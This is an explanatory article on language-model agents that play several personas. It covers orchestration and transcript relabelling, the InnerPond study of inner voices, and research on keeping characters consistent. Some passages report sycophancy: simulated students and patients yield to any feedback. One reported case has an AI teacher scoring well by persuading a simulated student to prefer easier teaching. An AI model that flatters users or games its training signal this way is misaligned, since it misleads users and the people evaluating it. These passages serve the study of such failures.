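# Language model agents that play several characters or selves: keeping each one consistent while letting it respond

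## How one language model is made to speak as several characters

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their makers have trained to answer as one helpful character. Developers can also make a single model speak as several characters, who talk with one another and with a person in the same conversation. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such work, describes simulated software firms in which a chief executive, engineers and testers divide up a coding job, panels of medical experts who confer over a case, and a simulated community whose members have names, ages and personality traits. Other systems give separate voices to the sides of one person, such as the side that wants to move abroad and the side that would rather stay.

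Each character in such a system is an agent, a running instance of the model with its own instructions and view of the conversation. The character the instructions describe is the agent's persona, which can be a role, a viewpoint, a personality or one side of a person.

### Writing a persona

The persona usually sits in the system prompt, a block of instructions that the developer places before the conversation. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting best practices*, gives a one-sentence example, "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python", and keeps the user's question in a separate message. For a character that has to stay consistent over a longer exchange, Anthropic recommends describing its personality, background and quirks, and listing likely situations with the replies expected in them.

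Researchers who need hundreds of characters automate the writing. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) simulated people seeking advice. Their program randomly chose values for fields such as age, occupation, city, the problem at hand, an emotion and its intensity, and traits such as assertiveness. One model call discarded combinations that made no sense, such as an 18-year-old student planning a retirement pension, and another turned each remaining combination into a short description beginning "You are". The prompt for the character who listens to these people consists largely of prohibitions against lists, lectures, structured advice, and talking like an AI. These prohibitions illustrate a common difficulty in writing persona prompts. Most personas require a model to behave differently from its default assistant character, the helpful identity it was trained to have when nobody supplies another.

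One model can play all the parts because only the text it is given has to change between them. Its weights, the numbers fixed during training, are the same in every call, and in the basic set-up it keeps no memory from one call to the next. A description of a cautious accountant makes different replies likely than a description of a gambler does. Tseng and colleagues report that putting the persona directly into the prompt is the predominant method, because it is simple and needs no retraining. "Two agents" are therefore often two series of calls to the same model with different text at the top, so they share the same knowledge and blind spots. A developer can also run each agent on a different model, as Luo and Laban did in six of their nine pairings.

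Tseng and colleagues distinguish role-playing, where the model takes on a persona, from personalisation, where the model adapts to facts about the user. An agent that voices one side of the user does both, because it plays a character based on the user, who has the final say on whether the portrayal is accurate.

### One round of conversation

Suppose Ana wants to know whether to sell her flat and buy a narrowboat, and a developer has set up two agents, a Saver and a Traveller, to discuss it with her. An orchestrator, which is a program or prompt, decides which agent speaks next and what input each one receives.

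Ana's question is the first entry in the transcript. The orchestrator picks the Saver, joins the Saver's system prompt to the transcript, and sends both to the model. It adds the model's reply to the transcript under the Saver's name. Then it does the same for the Traveller, using the transcript that now includes the Saver's reply. That ends the round, and the next one starts with both replies in the transcript.

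The rule for picking a speaker can be very simple. In *SPASM*, the two parties alternate. After a set number of turns, another model call starts checking the last few messages and ends the conversation if the advice-seeker has said thanks or goodbye. Each party is also limited to 25 turns. In *InnerPond* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a system in which a person's inner voices talk to each other, the orchestrator is a prompt that gives the next turn to whichever voice has just been asked a direct question.

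The persona prompt normally stays the same in every round, while the transcript keeps growing. By the twentieth turn, a paragraph of character description is followed by pages of dialogue, much of it from the other character. Each agent's replies become part of the other's input, so any influence the characters have on each other comes through the transcript.

This makes it important to mark who said what. Chat models learn from conversations with two labels, "user" and "assistant", and they learn to continue the assistant's side. Two agents do not fit this scheme, because each is the assistant from its own point of view. If the program files the Saver's lines under "assistant" and the Traveller's under "user", and sends that one version to both, the Traveller receives its own words marked as someone else's and the Saver's words marked as its own. Luo and Laban's remedy is to store each line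 with the plain name of its speaker, and to relabel the whole transcript for each agent just before the call. With four lines from Ana's conversation it would look like this:

| Words in the transcript | Stored speaker | Label in the Saver's copy | Label in the Traveller's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should I sell the flat and buy a narrowboat? | Ana | partner (Ana) | partner (Ana) |
| Not before you have a year's costs put by. | Saver | self | partner (Saver) |
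| You said that three years ago. | Traveller | partner (Traveller) | self |
| Three years ago the roof was leaking. | Saver | self | partner (Saver) |

The words and their order are identical in both copies. In symbols, the stored history is a list of pairs $(s_k, c_k)$, speaker and content, and for agent $i$ the program replaces $s_k$ with "self" if $s_k = i$ and with "partner" otherwise. Call the result $C_t^{(i)}$ and the agent's system prompt $S_i$. The model then draws the agent's next line from

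$$y_{t+1}^{(i)} \sim p_\theta\left(\cdot \mid S_i,\, C_t^{(i)}\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. When one model plays everybody, $\theta$ is the only term that carries no $i$.

Luo and Laban print a conversation that went wrong under the ordinary labels. The persona was a person overwhelmed by financial planning. After one piece of advice, this advice-seeker asked the adviser, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?", and ten turns later offered the adviser a sympathetic ear. This failure, in which an agent drops its own role and takes on its partner's, is called echoing. Luo and Laban hypothesize three causes, one of which is mismatched labels. They tested only two-party conversations. They describe an extension to three or more speakers with separate partner labels, as in the table, but did not test it.

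### One call or many

A developer can also describe all the characters in one prompt and request the whole conversation in a single answer. This is called multi-persona prompting, and Solo Performance Prompting is a well-known version of it. It needs no orchestrator or relabelling, and it takes one model call for the whole conversation instead of one per line.

The two arrangements differ most in what the characters can keep from each other. With separate calls, the model writes the Saver's lines without seeing the Traveller's system prompt. If that prompt contains a secret, such as the fact that Ana has already looked at boats, the model can learn of it only from what the Traveller says. The developer can also hide part of the transcript from one agent, or make one agent's answers more random than the other's. In a single call, the model sees both characters' instructions while it writes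 the Saver's objection and then the Traveller's answer, and Ana cannot interrupt until the scene is finished.

Luo and Laban prove that separate calls can do everything a single prompt can, and more. If a conversation-writing set-up uses one prompt and one group of settings throughout, separate calls can reproduce its output with exactly the same probabilities, provided the developer gives every role that prompt and those settings. The proof is almost immediate, and Luo and Laban conclude only that separate calls give more control over each role, without guaranteeing better conversations. Agents that imitate the single call in this way all share one prompt, so they have no private instructions.

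### The self as a set of speakers

Psychologists described a person as several speakers long before language model agents existed. Dialogical Self Theory, which Hermans, Kempen and VanLoon set out in *The Dialogical Self* (1992), is the most relevant version for systems that voice the sides of one person. Hermans (2001) restates its central claim that the self is a "dynamic multiplicity of relatively autonomous I-positions". An I-position is a standpoint from which a person can speak as "I", such as "I as a father" or "I as an ambitious worker". The "I" moves among these positions as time and situation change, and can give each one a voice, so that they question, contradict or even ridicule one another like characters in a story.

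Hermans draws this partly from William James, who wrote of rivalry among a person's different selves, and partly from the literary scholar Mikhail Bakhtin, who argued that Dostoevsky's characters think independently of the author and have their own views of the world. In Hermans's example, a man's children want him to come out with them. As a father he would like to go, but as an ambitious worker he has a job to finish with a colleague. He asks his friend John, who enjoys the children's company, to take them until he can join. The compromise between these two positions depends on other people, whom the theory counts as part of the man's extended self.

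The theory's other terms describe movement. Positioning is placing oneself in relation to someone or something, as agreeing or opposed, close or distant, and other people can also position us. *The synthetic position* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes counter-positioning as one voice genuinely opposing another. Repositioning is a shift to a new position in response. Hermans and Hermans-Konopka, in *Dialogical Self Theory*, mention a smoker who also worries about his health and comes to an agreement with himself. "I as a smoker" is one position, the worry counters it, and the agreement changes both. Their book also describes a meta-position, from which a person steps outside the separate positions and looks at how they relate. The orchestrator also stands above the individual voices, but it hands out turns. A meta-position is a way of understanding oneself, so in Ana's case only Ana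 can take it.

Two related ideas often come up alongside this one. Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1985) describes a mind as made of many smaller processes, which Minsky also calls agents, such as a Builder that stacks a child's blocks and a Wrecker that knocks them down. Internal Family Systems, a psychotherapy that Richard Schwartz developed in the 1980s, treats a person as a family of lasting inner "parts" that a calmer core Self can learn to lead. Rowan prefers I-positions to older notions of parts and subpersonalities because I-positions come and go with the situation, so nobody has to regard them as solid, continuous things. A persona prompt is much more like a part, because it is a fixed paragraph. Unless someone rewrites it, the character can change only through the transcript.

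### What can stay and what can change

Staying in character involves at least four things: the character's facts, its manner of speaking, its stance on the question, and whom it speaks for. Suppose the Saver carries Ana's memory of a year when she could not pay the rent. It speaks drily and briefly, thinks Ana should keep the flat, and speaks for her wish for security rather than for the Traveller's cause or as a generally helpful assistant. An agent is consistent if it keeps all four throughout a conversation, and flexible if it adjusts what it says, or the views it holds, in response to the user or other agents.

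Consistency and responsiveness conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can change its position while keeping its voice and concerns. If Ana mentions that she has two years' costs in the bank and a tenant lined up, the Saver can withdraw its objection and still be recognisable: terse, mindful of the bad year, and now asking about the terms of the tenant's contract. Conversely, an agent may insist to the very end on keeping the flat while slipping into the default assistant's cheerful bullet points. A test of stance alone would miss that loss of character and wrongly count the Saver's change of position as a failure.

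The failures that researchers have named also differ in which of the four they affect. Conformity, where an agent changes its stated opinion to match the group's, affects stance. Sycophancy, where a model agrees with or pleases the user at the expense of accuracy or its own stated view, also mostly affects stance. Echoing affects whom the agent speaks for. Luo and Laban's advice-seeker still talked sensibly about budgets, but it spoke as the adviser. Persona drift, the gradual, unintended departure of an agent from its persona as a conversation goes on, can affect any of the four.

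The developer has to decide which of these to keep fixed, which to let change, and what counts as a good enough reason for a change. Dialogical Self Theory gives reasons for both stability and change. It associates health with voices that answer and change one another, yet on Du and colleagues' reading a position can develop only if it meets another that resists it. Ana can't test her plan against a Saver that gives way at the first challenge, but one that gives the same reply to everything she says will be useless to her by the fifth exchange. The developer also has to decide separately how readily Ana and the Traveller can change the Saver's position, since a reason that ought to persuade the Saver when it comes from Ana may deserve much less weight when it comes from another character written by the same model.

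## InnerPond, a system in which a person's inner voices talk to each other

Jeon and colleagues, at Seoul National University, built InnerPond, a web application for people choosing between two careers. A language model uses a questionnaire about the user to create about ten characters, each of which speaks for one side of that person. The user can talk to one character alone, or put two in conversation and either watch or join in. InnerPond is a good case for studying consistency because people have used it, which makes it easier to judge whether a character should keep its position or change it. Its makers also published the instructions meant to keep a character consistent, along with users' complaints about characters that would not change. *MIND*, by Chen, Li and colleagues, also proposes an inner dialogue among several agents, as a form of psychological healing.

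Jeon and colleagues built InnerPond, which they call a research probe, to learn how people respond to meeting their inner voices as separate agents. They did not set out to measure whether InnerPond helps the people who use it.

### From a debate arena to a pond

The design had three goals, all drawn from Dialogical Self Theory. The voices should be able to coexist without one of them winning. Each should get equal attention, including the ones a person usually ignores. The user should also be able to see, from the meta-position, how the voices relate to one another.

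The researchers first considered a group chat where the voices would debate in real time, but they dropped it because a debate implies that one side must win. Next they represented each voice as a digital stone that the user could place on a map. This gave every voice a visible place, but it also made the voices look separate and fixed. A Zen garden seemed too still for voices that are supposed to move. They settled on lotus leaves, which float apart on the surface of a pond and share roots beneath it. The user sees the whole pond from above, so the screen offers something like the meta-position. The researchers report no comparison of the three versions with users, so the argument for the pond rests on their own reasoning.

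The stones came from a therapy called Composing the Self, in which a client chooses stones to stand for I-positions and then speaks for each one. Jeon and colleagues thought this required a lot of self-awareness from someone starting from scratch, so they had the model propose the voices and speak for them. They condensed the therapy's seven steps into four stages, which users could visit in any order.

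| Steps in the stone therapy | Stage in InnerPond | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Choose stones, name them | I-position construction | Edits voices that the model has proposed, and talks to them singly |
| Arrange the stones, examine them, move them | Relational positioning | Moves, resizes and recolours the leaves |
| Speak for each stone | Dialogical exchange | Watches or joins a conversation between two voices |
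| Reflect on the whole | Reflective snapshot | Saves a dated picture of the pond |

Having a model speak for a person's inner voices creates a problem of consistency. A client who speaks for a stone can change what the stone represents mid-sentence, but in InnerPond the model speaks from a profile written beforehand.

### How a questionnaire becomes ten voices

A week before using InnerPond, each participant spent about ten minutes on an online survey. It asked about age, education and living situation, and included a short test of the "Big Five" personality traits and an inventory of work values such as security and independence. Participants also listed three strengths and three weaknesses. For each of the two careers, they explained why they were considering it, what they hoped for and feared, and what they had done to prepare. The researchers converted the test scores into short paragraphs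 of prose, which a language model can use more easily than numbers.

One of the resulting profiles belonged to a participant Jeon and colleagues call P6, a 24-year-old business student in Seoul who lived with her parents. She was deciding between becoming an accountant at a major firm and starting a food business. Her parents had recommended accounting, and she liked its income and security. She had taken leave from university and studied accounting for two years, but she put her chances at about even and feared failing the certification exam. Cooking made her worries disappear, though she had little experience beyond trying recipes from videos. She listed worrying a lot as one of her weaknesses.

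The model received the profile, a short explanation of Dialogical Self Theory, and a request for ten I-positions. Some had to concern both careers and the rest only one, with as little overlap as possible. Each voice had a name beginning with "Myself", such as "Myself, Seeking Stability", and a one-sentence core viewpoint expressing how it thinks. Each also had a first-person narrative in informal Korean that explained its motives and ended with what it needed. The prompt told the model not to cite the profile directly, so the narrative would read like inner speech.

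The model therefore has to guess much of what a voice expresses. A profile may mention that someone finds a job attractive, but the model has to supply the longing or fear behind it. P5, a doctoral student, received a voice that longed for the prestige of a professorship. She objected that she simply thought it was an honourable job, and that the voice made her sound thirsty for recognition.

Users could correct such guesses by rewriting a voice, deleting it or adding a new one. A feature called Story Enrichment also looked for underdeveloped parts of a narrative and generated two or three questions, such as "What does this lotus leaf truly want?", whose answers were added to the narrative. P3 began with a vague voice that wanted to contribute to society. After she answered a question about which social problems she wanted to solve, the voice considered what she might work on as a lawyer.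 P6 changed "economic stability" to "economic abundance" in one of her voices, which gave it a noticeably different ambition.

These edits are also InnerPond's explicit way of changing a character. During a conversation, the instructions allow far less.

### An agent that may not abandon its position

In a one-to-one conversation, the agent's system prompt contains the voice's profile and a set of rules. The highest-priority rule requires "unwavering consistency" with the core viewpoint and narrative, and adds, "Never abandon your position, even when challenged." The agent's reasoning must never contradict its position. The agent may acknowledge the user's legitimate concerns, but must then return to why its perspective is an important part of who the user truly is.

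Other instructions soften this a little. The agent is supposed to help the user understand one side of themselves without trying to convince them that this side alone is right. It should respond to the particular person rather than give general advice, and speak as part of the user's inner dialogue, in the informal Korean of an online chat, rather than as an outside adviser.

The prompt fixes a character's facts and manner through the narrative, its stance through the core viewpoint, and its loyalty by making it a part of the user. The agent has to preserve all of these alike. An agent that speaks for P6's fear of the exam is therefore not allowed to conclude that she is ready for it, even if she gives it good reasons, because that would contradict the position it exists to express. The researchers chose lotus leaves over stones partly because stones suggested that identities are fixed, yet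 their prompt keeps each voice largely fixed.

The rule is a sensible guard against sycophancy, as P13's conversation illustrates. He challenged a voice that craved quick success by asking whether he should lower his expectations. It answered that he would regret doing so, and he could not refute it. He told the researchers that he had tried to be uncooperative and that the voice had still matched what was inside him.

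That exchange is the study's clearest support for keeping a character firm. Firmness let P13 test a thought against an opponent that pushed back and that he recognised as part of himself. The exchange does not establish that he really would regret lowering his expectations.

### Putting two voices in conversation

P10 was weighing a PhD against company jobs. She selected two leaves from her pond, "Myself, Anticipating a PhD" and "Myself, Worried About Finances". The program then sent both to the model with instructions to classify their relationship and write three questions for them to discuss.

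The classification determines what kind of questions the user sees. If the model classifies two voices as conflicting, it generates questions about trade-offs, practical decisions and possible ways to reconcile them. For complementary voices, the questions are about how they can work together, and for unrelated voices, they are about what motivates each. P10 chose the question "What are the minimum conditions to continue researching despite reduced income?" She was hoping for clues to her current concerns, and the question helped her express an inner conflict that she had found hard to put into words.

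A suggested topic can also settle a lot in advance. This question presupposes that she will continue in research and leaves only the terms open. That suits a system meant to help voices coexist, because the worried voice can set conditions without having to defeat the hopeful one. But if the question had been whether she should take a company job, the two agents would probably have discussed different parts of her life.

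Once P10 had chosen, the orchestrating prompt managed turns among the two agents and P10 herself so that nobody dominated. The orchestrator let an agent answer questions addressed to it. When one voice made a challenging argument, the orchestrator invited the opposing voice to refute it, a rule that resembles the abandoned debate arena. For example, if the PhD voice had argued that a few lean years would be worth it, the orchestrator would have prompted the financial voice to respond.

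P10 could type a message and press "Send", and the agents would respond to her while keeping their core identities. She could also press "Skip" to let them carry on without her. Each time a user skipped, the program inserted a message for the agents: "Do not repeat viewpoints; engage more deeply with each other's perspectives."

This message is needed because two agents with fixed viewpoints and no new information from the user soon run out of things to say. It prompts them to engage with each other's reasons but doesn't permit them to change their minds. An agent can comply by finding a new argument for the same conclusion, which may keep the conversation interesting for a while without advancing it.

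The researchers did all of this by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without a separate multi-agent framework. They chose this Anthropic model for its ability in Korean. It dates from 2024, and newer models may follow the same instructions differently.

### Seventeen people choosing between careers

Jeon and colleagues recruited 17 people through university communities in South Korea, ten women and seven men between 21 and 37. All were deciding between two careers and had either recently graduated or expected to graduate within three years. Each attended a session of about two hours in a quiet room with dim lights and meditative music. One researcher guided the participant and conducted interviews while another watched the shared screen and took notes. Two weeks later, 16 participants also gave a telephone interview. The researchers then looked for themes in the interviews, notes and logs of what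 participants had done in InnerPond.

Some of the insight participants described may have come from discussing themselves with an attentive researcher, or from filling in a detailed survey about their careers a week earlier, rather than from using InnerPond. They had 55 minutes with the system: 25 to build and question their voices, 5 to arrange them, 15 for conversations between voices and 10 to explore freely. The interviews scheduled before, between and after these activities also added up to 55 minutes.

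The study had no comparison group, which could have helped to separate these causes. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare InnerPond with a single agent, so they cannot say what having several voices added. They also had no outcome measure, such as a test of how certain people felt about their choice before and after. The evidence is what people did with the system and what they said about it. Designers can learn from it what kinds of experience to expect, but not how common those would be elsewhere. Jeon and colleagues add that South Koreans' generally positive attitude to AI may have made participants more open to voices written by a model.

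Nine of the 17 participants kept every voice the model wrote, and the others removed only one or two. Twelve added voices of their own, 1.67 on average, and participants ended up with about 11 each. One man, P4, added a voice that believed in itself to balance one that was anxious about being ordinary. All 17 used Story Enrichment, answering its questions an average of about 12 times.

The high rate of acceptance suggests that the voices were plausible, but nearly anyone choosing a career will recognise a voice that fears uncertainty or wants recognition. More specific voices are better evidence that the model's picture of a person was accurate. For example, a voice that found administrative work rewarding seemed authentic to P11 because its narrative matched her belief that supporting an organisation from behind the scenes was more meaningful.

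Participants talked one-on-one with only about five of their voices, usually those that made them tense or curious. Some asked several voices the same question and compared the answers. One participant, P7, asked a group of related voices whether to choose what she loved or what she was good at. The voices were stable enough for her to adapt to each one, and she noticed herself encouraging the uncertain ones and pointing out risks to the optimistic ones.

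Conversations between two voices let people watch an argument they normally had in their heads. P17 called it a "proxy battle", in which ideas could clash without him being caught in the middle. P2 found that he could see both sides more evenly, since one side usually took over when he thought alone. P8 instead paired two voices that seemed similar, one that wanted a stable life and one that was sensitive to other people's judgments, and because of that similarity she expected little. Afterwards she thought that these two voices explained her best, and that together they had been shaping her recent thoughts about work.

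People also used their own turns to push the voices towards agreement. P15 asked a pair, "What do you agree on?" P4 questioned whether economic freedom and meaningful work were really separate. In these cases the user did the reconciling that the agents' instructions left out. This was close to the role the designers hoped users would take, as mediators who could see the whole pond.

Some participants still referred to the session two weeks later. P8 had realised that she avoided situations in which others might judge her, and now wanted to face them. P11 recognised that anxiety had led her to apply for jobs she did not want. A professor's comment about his indecisiveness resonated with P4 because he had already seen the problem laid out in InnerPond. These accounts are detailed and appear sincere, but we cannot tell from them whether a diary or a conversation with a friend would have had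 the same effect.

### Voices that people did not recognise

When a voice seemed wrong, some participants deleted it immediately, but more often they kept it. P3 did not recognise a voice that felt drained by socialising. Seeing it listed with the same weight as the others made her consider it more seriously, and she left it in. P17 at first denied a voice that spoke of his lack of expertise. As they talked, he began to think it could be part of him, an anxiety he had not had the time or energy to notice.

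Jeon and colleagues use such cases to argue against making agents match the user as closely as possible. A voice that matches perfectly may be comforting, but it can also confirm a user's tentative or limiting view of themselves. A voice that is slightly off gives them something to question, revise or resist. Jeon and colleagues call this slight mismatch productive misalignment and recommend keeping it within careful bounds.

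This experience depends on consistency, because a voice has to keep its position after the user rejects it for the user to reconsider it. If P17's agent had agreed with his first denial, the conversation would have ended before he noticed anything. So the rule against abandoning a position probably helped produce one of the experiences participants valued most.

The same rule makes P17's change of mind harder to interpret. His agent had instructions to keep returning to why its perspective was an important part of who he truly was. A person who hears this repeatedly, in something like their own inner voice, may accept a description because it is true or just because they keep hearing it. Jeon and colleagues warn that voices written by a model do not reflect the user neutrally, and that users may accept unfamiliar ones without enough thought. They consider adolescents and people with mental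 health difficulties especially vulnerable. As safeguards, InnerPond presented each voice as provisional and let users edit or delete it.

Those safeguards leave the decision with the user, but they don't show whether the user discovered something or absorbed a suggestion. The researchers could have tested this by mixing in a few voices written from other people's profiles. If participants had come to recognise themselves in those voices just as often, productive misalignment would look much more like suggestion. Without such a test, the cases of P3 and P17 show that people can find an unfamiliar voice useful, but not whether what it told them was true.

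### Voices that went round in circles

A few participants found that a negative voice could become too entrenched. P11 felt drained after talking to a voice that was tense in relationships, and said a very negative self was tiring even though it was hers. P6 described her hesitant voice as caught in an endless loop of anxiety and indecision, and she did not feel it would offer a solution.

Both complaints arose in one-to-one conversations, where the published prompt requires an agent to return to its viewpoint after acknowledging the user's concerns. The message against repetition belonged to the "Skip" button in conversations between two voices. P6's agent was therefore largely following its instructions, and it had no comparable instruction to move on. The prompt probably contributed to the loop, but the researchers did not test the same voice with a looser prompt, so they cannot say how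 much.

The content of the character probably also mattered. When P13 challenged his ambitious voice, it answered with a consequence he had to consider. A hesitant voice has less to offer, since staying in character mostly means hesitating more. The same rule can therefore make one voice a useful opponent and another tiresome. Relaxing it for every voice might fix P6's problem but make P13's conversation worse.

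Conversations between voices also became repetitive despite the inserted message, and participants stepped in when one reached an impasse or began to repeat itself. P4's question about economic freedom and meaningful work added something that neither agent had supplied. Stepping in like this requires confidence, though, and P4 himself had trouble thinking of questions to start his one-to-one conversations because he was not used to examining himself. P14 expected more guidance from the AI and found it hard to keep a conversation going on his own.

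Jeon and colleagues discuss these difficulties as a matter of agency. InnerPond gave everyone the same wide range of actions, but some people felt less able to use them. The researchers suggest offering more guidance when a user hesitates and withdrawing it as the user gains confidence. Repetition raises the same problem. If an agent cannot change its position, the user has to introduce anything new, which is likely to be hardest for someone who doesn't know what to ask.

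### Consistency as "coherent evolution"

Jeon and colleagues conclude that when an agent represents part of the user, keeping its voice consistent makes it credible and recognisable, but can also trap the user in an unproductive exchange. They reject letting agents shift whenever a user objects, because a voice that yields too readily stops being a separate perspective. They recommend "coherent evolution", in which a voice keeps a recognisable standpoint while shifting along with the user's understanding of their different selves. Li (2026), in *AutoPersonas*, similarly requires agents that play a character over long periods to remain identifiable as they adapt to new events and relationships.

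The idea of coherent evolution describes a good result but not how to get it. New facts are the easy case. Ana's savings, for example, give the Saver a reason to withdraw its objection. But suppose P10 told her financial voice only that she was tired of worrying about money. She might have come to understand that the worry was her parents' and not her own, in which case the voice should change. Or she might just have wanted it to be quiet. An agent that follows the user's evolving understanding has to tell whether it is following her growth or giving in to her. The words in the transcript might be identical in both cases, and coherent evolution doesn't yet include a way to distinguish them.

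InnerPond already let users edit an agent's profile, which offers a partial solution. The agent could hold its position during a conversation, and the user could rewrite its profile afterwards if their view had changed. Every change would then be deliberate and visible, but the user would have to leave the conversation and decide what the voice should have learned from it. That may be the difficult part for someone in P6's situation, stuck with a voice that cannot decide.

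Coherent evolution is a proposal prompted by users' complaints, not a finding, because no agent in the study was designed to evolve. The researchers logged the conversations but did not report how closely the agents kept to their profiles. The prompt called for unwavering consistency, and users described some voices as stuck, but others may have drifted without anyone mentioning it. A single session also left little time for a voice to develop. The authors suggest that a longer study could let I-positions evolve, merge and fade as a person returns to the pond.

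## The case for holding each character fixed

Jeon and colleagues came to favour voices that evolve, but they had instructed InnerPond's agents never to abandon a position. Some researchers would defend that instruction. *Building Better AI Agents* (Sun, Zhan and Such, 2024), a position paper on chatbots with personas, calls consistency the "top priority". On this view, a change in a character is a fault unless the developer planned for it. The reasons for keeping a character fixed depend on its purpose, which may be to oppose the user's thinking, stand in for a real person, or keep a user company over many conversations.

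### A voice that can refuse to agree

Suppose Ana tells the Saver, without giving any figures, that she has probably saved enough for the boat. If the Saver agrees, she has gained something only if it might have disagreed. We can state this as a ratio. Write $C$ for the event that the Saver concedes. Its concession should raise the odds Ana gives to her argument being sound by the factor

$$\frac{P(C \mid \text{sound argument})}{P(C \mid \text{unsound argument})}$$

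A Saver that concedes to every argument has a ratio of 1, so its agreement doesn't tell Ana whether her argument is sound. If it conceded to eight in ten sound arguments and one in ten unsound ones, the ratio would be 8, and its agreement would be evidence that her argument is sound.

Like an agent that always yields, an agent with no view of its own is a poor test of an argument. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), language models played users who tried to persuade an assistant. On topics where the assistant had no leaning, the success rates of the strongest and weakest persuaders differed by only 6.3 percentage points. Where it already held an opinion, success depended on the quality of the argument. To find out whether her reasons are good, Ana therefore needs a Saver that starts with a position and defends it.

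### Simulated people who change too easily

Developers also use personas to simulate patients, students and voters. These simulations serve as measurements, and a character that changes on its own makes them unreliable. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe simulated patients with depression who are "instantly cured" after a few turns of counselling. They also describe an attempt to train an AI teacher on a simulated student with a preferred way of learning. The teacher could easily persuade the student to prefer whatever was easier to teach, and so could score well without teaching better.

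Such errors can affect real people. *The Average Patient* (2026) cites a randomised study of more than ninety novice counsellors, in which practice with simulated clients changed the counsellors' measured skill. A trainee whose simulated patients all cheer up after one kind remark may learn to expect the same of real ones. *Toward Accessible Psychotherapy Training Using AI-Driven Interactive Patient Avatars* (2026) lists occasional "overly cooperative" behaviour among the limitations of its simulated patient. In education, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) warns that simulated students whose confusion clears up unrealistically fast can make weak tutoring look successful.

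The most direct evidence comes from Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* They told a model to play a student who had given a wrong answer, then varied the teacher's feedback. Take a student who works out 82 − 25 as 63 by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Targeted feedback would explain borrowing. Misaligned feedback would address some other plausible mistake, and generic feedback would just call the answer wrong. A real student with this misconception should correct the answer much more often after the explanation of borrowing. Do and colleagues' Selective Flip Score measures the difference:

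$$\text{SFS} = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

where $F_T$, $F_M$ and $F_G$ are the shares of students who switch to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A score near 1 means that the student changes only for the relevant reason, and a score near 0 means that the content of the feedback makes no difference.

No score exceeded 0.14 across seven openly available models, two sets of mathematics problems and two prompts. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, corrected 96% of its arithmetic answers after targeted feedback, 94% after misaligned feedback and 93% after generic feedback. Models that were better at solving problems were worse at playing students, because any hint of an error led them to solve the problem again from scratch.

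This design is weakened by a prompt that gave the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, since a student told exactly what to believe might hold on to the belief longer. Do and colleagues partly addressed this by having the models first explain the reasoning behind the wrong answer. Several models explained the misconception coherently and still dropped it at the first correction.

Simulated voters can go wrong in a similar way. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), agents playing Republicans and Democrats moved towards the political leaning of the underlying model, GPT-3.5, whether or not an agent without a party took part. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tested a single step, in which an agent reads other people's messages and revises its stance. Some, but not all, models differed significantly from human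 participants. Small errors at each step could compound over a long debate, and a researcher might then mistake the model's bias for the effect of the arguments.

But stability alone doesn't make a simulation valid. Real students learn and some voters change their minds, so a character that never did either would give false results. A character can also be stable without resembling any real person. Across 17 models, *The Average Patient* found that simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real people with the same total score on a questionnaire. On most questionnaires, the simulated patients reported nearly every symptom at a middling level.

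### A character the user can recognise

Sun and colleagues distinguish a persona from a list of traits. Sherlock Holmes and Hermione Granger are both brave and clever, so an agent told only to be brave and clever could resemble Holmes one day and Granger the next. Sun and colleagues argue that people trust a chatbot and form a lasting relationship with it only if it remains the same character. This is plausible, but they support it with earlier literature and did not test whether people trust a stable character more.

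The argument is stronger for systems with several voices. P7, the InnerPond user who adapted to each voice, could not have done so if the voices had swapped temperaments. In *AdaMARP* (2026), a framework for interactive stories, a judge considers whether a character would still be recognisable with the names removed. If the Saver and the Traveller failed that test, Ana would effectively have only one adviser.

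### How researchers train and score staying in character

Two projects from 2023 trained models toward this ideal and rewarded likeness to a fixed original. In *Character-LLM*, Shao and colleagues trained a separate model for each of several figures, such as Beethoven, on scenes that another model had written about the figure's life. In some "protective" scenes, the figure was puzzled by questions about things it could not know, such as computer programming. The researchers then interviewed the trained characters and had ChatGPT rate their memory, values, personality and stability, and whether they avoided knowledge they shouldn't have. In *RoleLLM*, Wang and colleagues trained models on questions and answers for 100 characters and scored how closely the wording of new answers matched reference answers.

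Later benchmarks cover more aspects of a character. The survey *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026) describes CharacterEval, which has 13 measures and 1,785 Chinese dialogues with 77 characters from novels and scripts. CharacterBench, which *Character-R1* (2026) uses, has 22,859 human-annotated samples and 11 dimensions, including memory, emotional expression and believability.

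The tests also differ in how long a character has to stay consistent. According to *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026), PersonaGym asks 200 personas a total of 10,000 questions but scores each answer separately, so it cannot detect a character that changes during a conversation. CoSER runs whole scenes from novels with one agent per character. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) applies checklists to conversations of several turns. Most items cover personality, style, behaviour and the limits of the character's knowledge, and one checks whether the agent remembers a fact from early in the conversation.

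In *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) found that how well agents kept their assigned personality traits in a discussion varied considerably with which models were paired. They gave pairs of agents high or low levels of the Big Five traits and had them discuss 100 ethical, social and political topics. Five models, four of which had also written the dialogues, then inferred the traits from the text.

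Abdulhai and colleagues went further and used consistency itself as the reward in training. Their main measure, prompt-to-line consistency, is the share of an agent's lines that fit its persona. For a persona prompt $P$ and lines $r_1, \dots, r_T$, it is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

where $J$ is 1 if a model acting as judge finds the line consistent with the prompt, and 0 otherwise. A second measure checks each line against the agent's earlier lines, and a third uses questions about the persona to check whether its beliefs have changed.

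These measures can disagree, because a model can depart from its persona without contradicting itself. In open-ended conversation, Llama-8B-Instruct scored 0.99 for agreement with its own earlier lines but only 0.62 for agreement with its persona.

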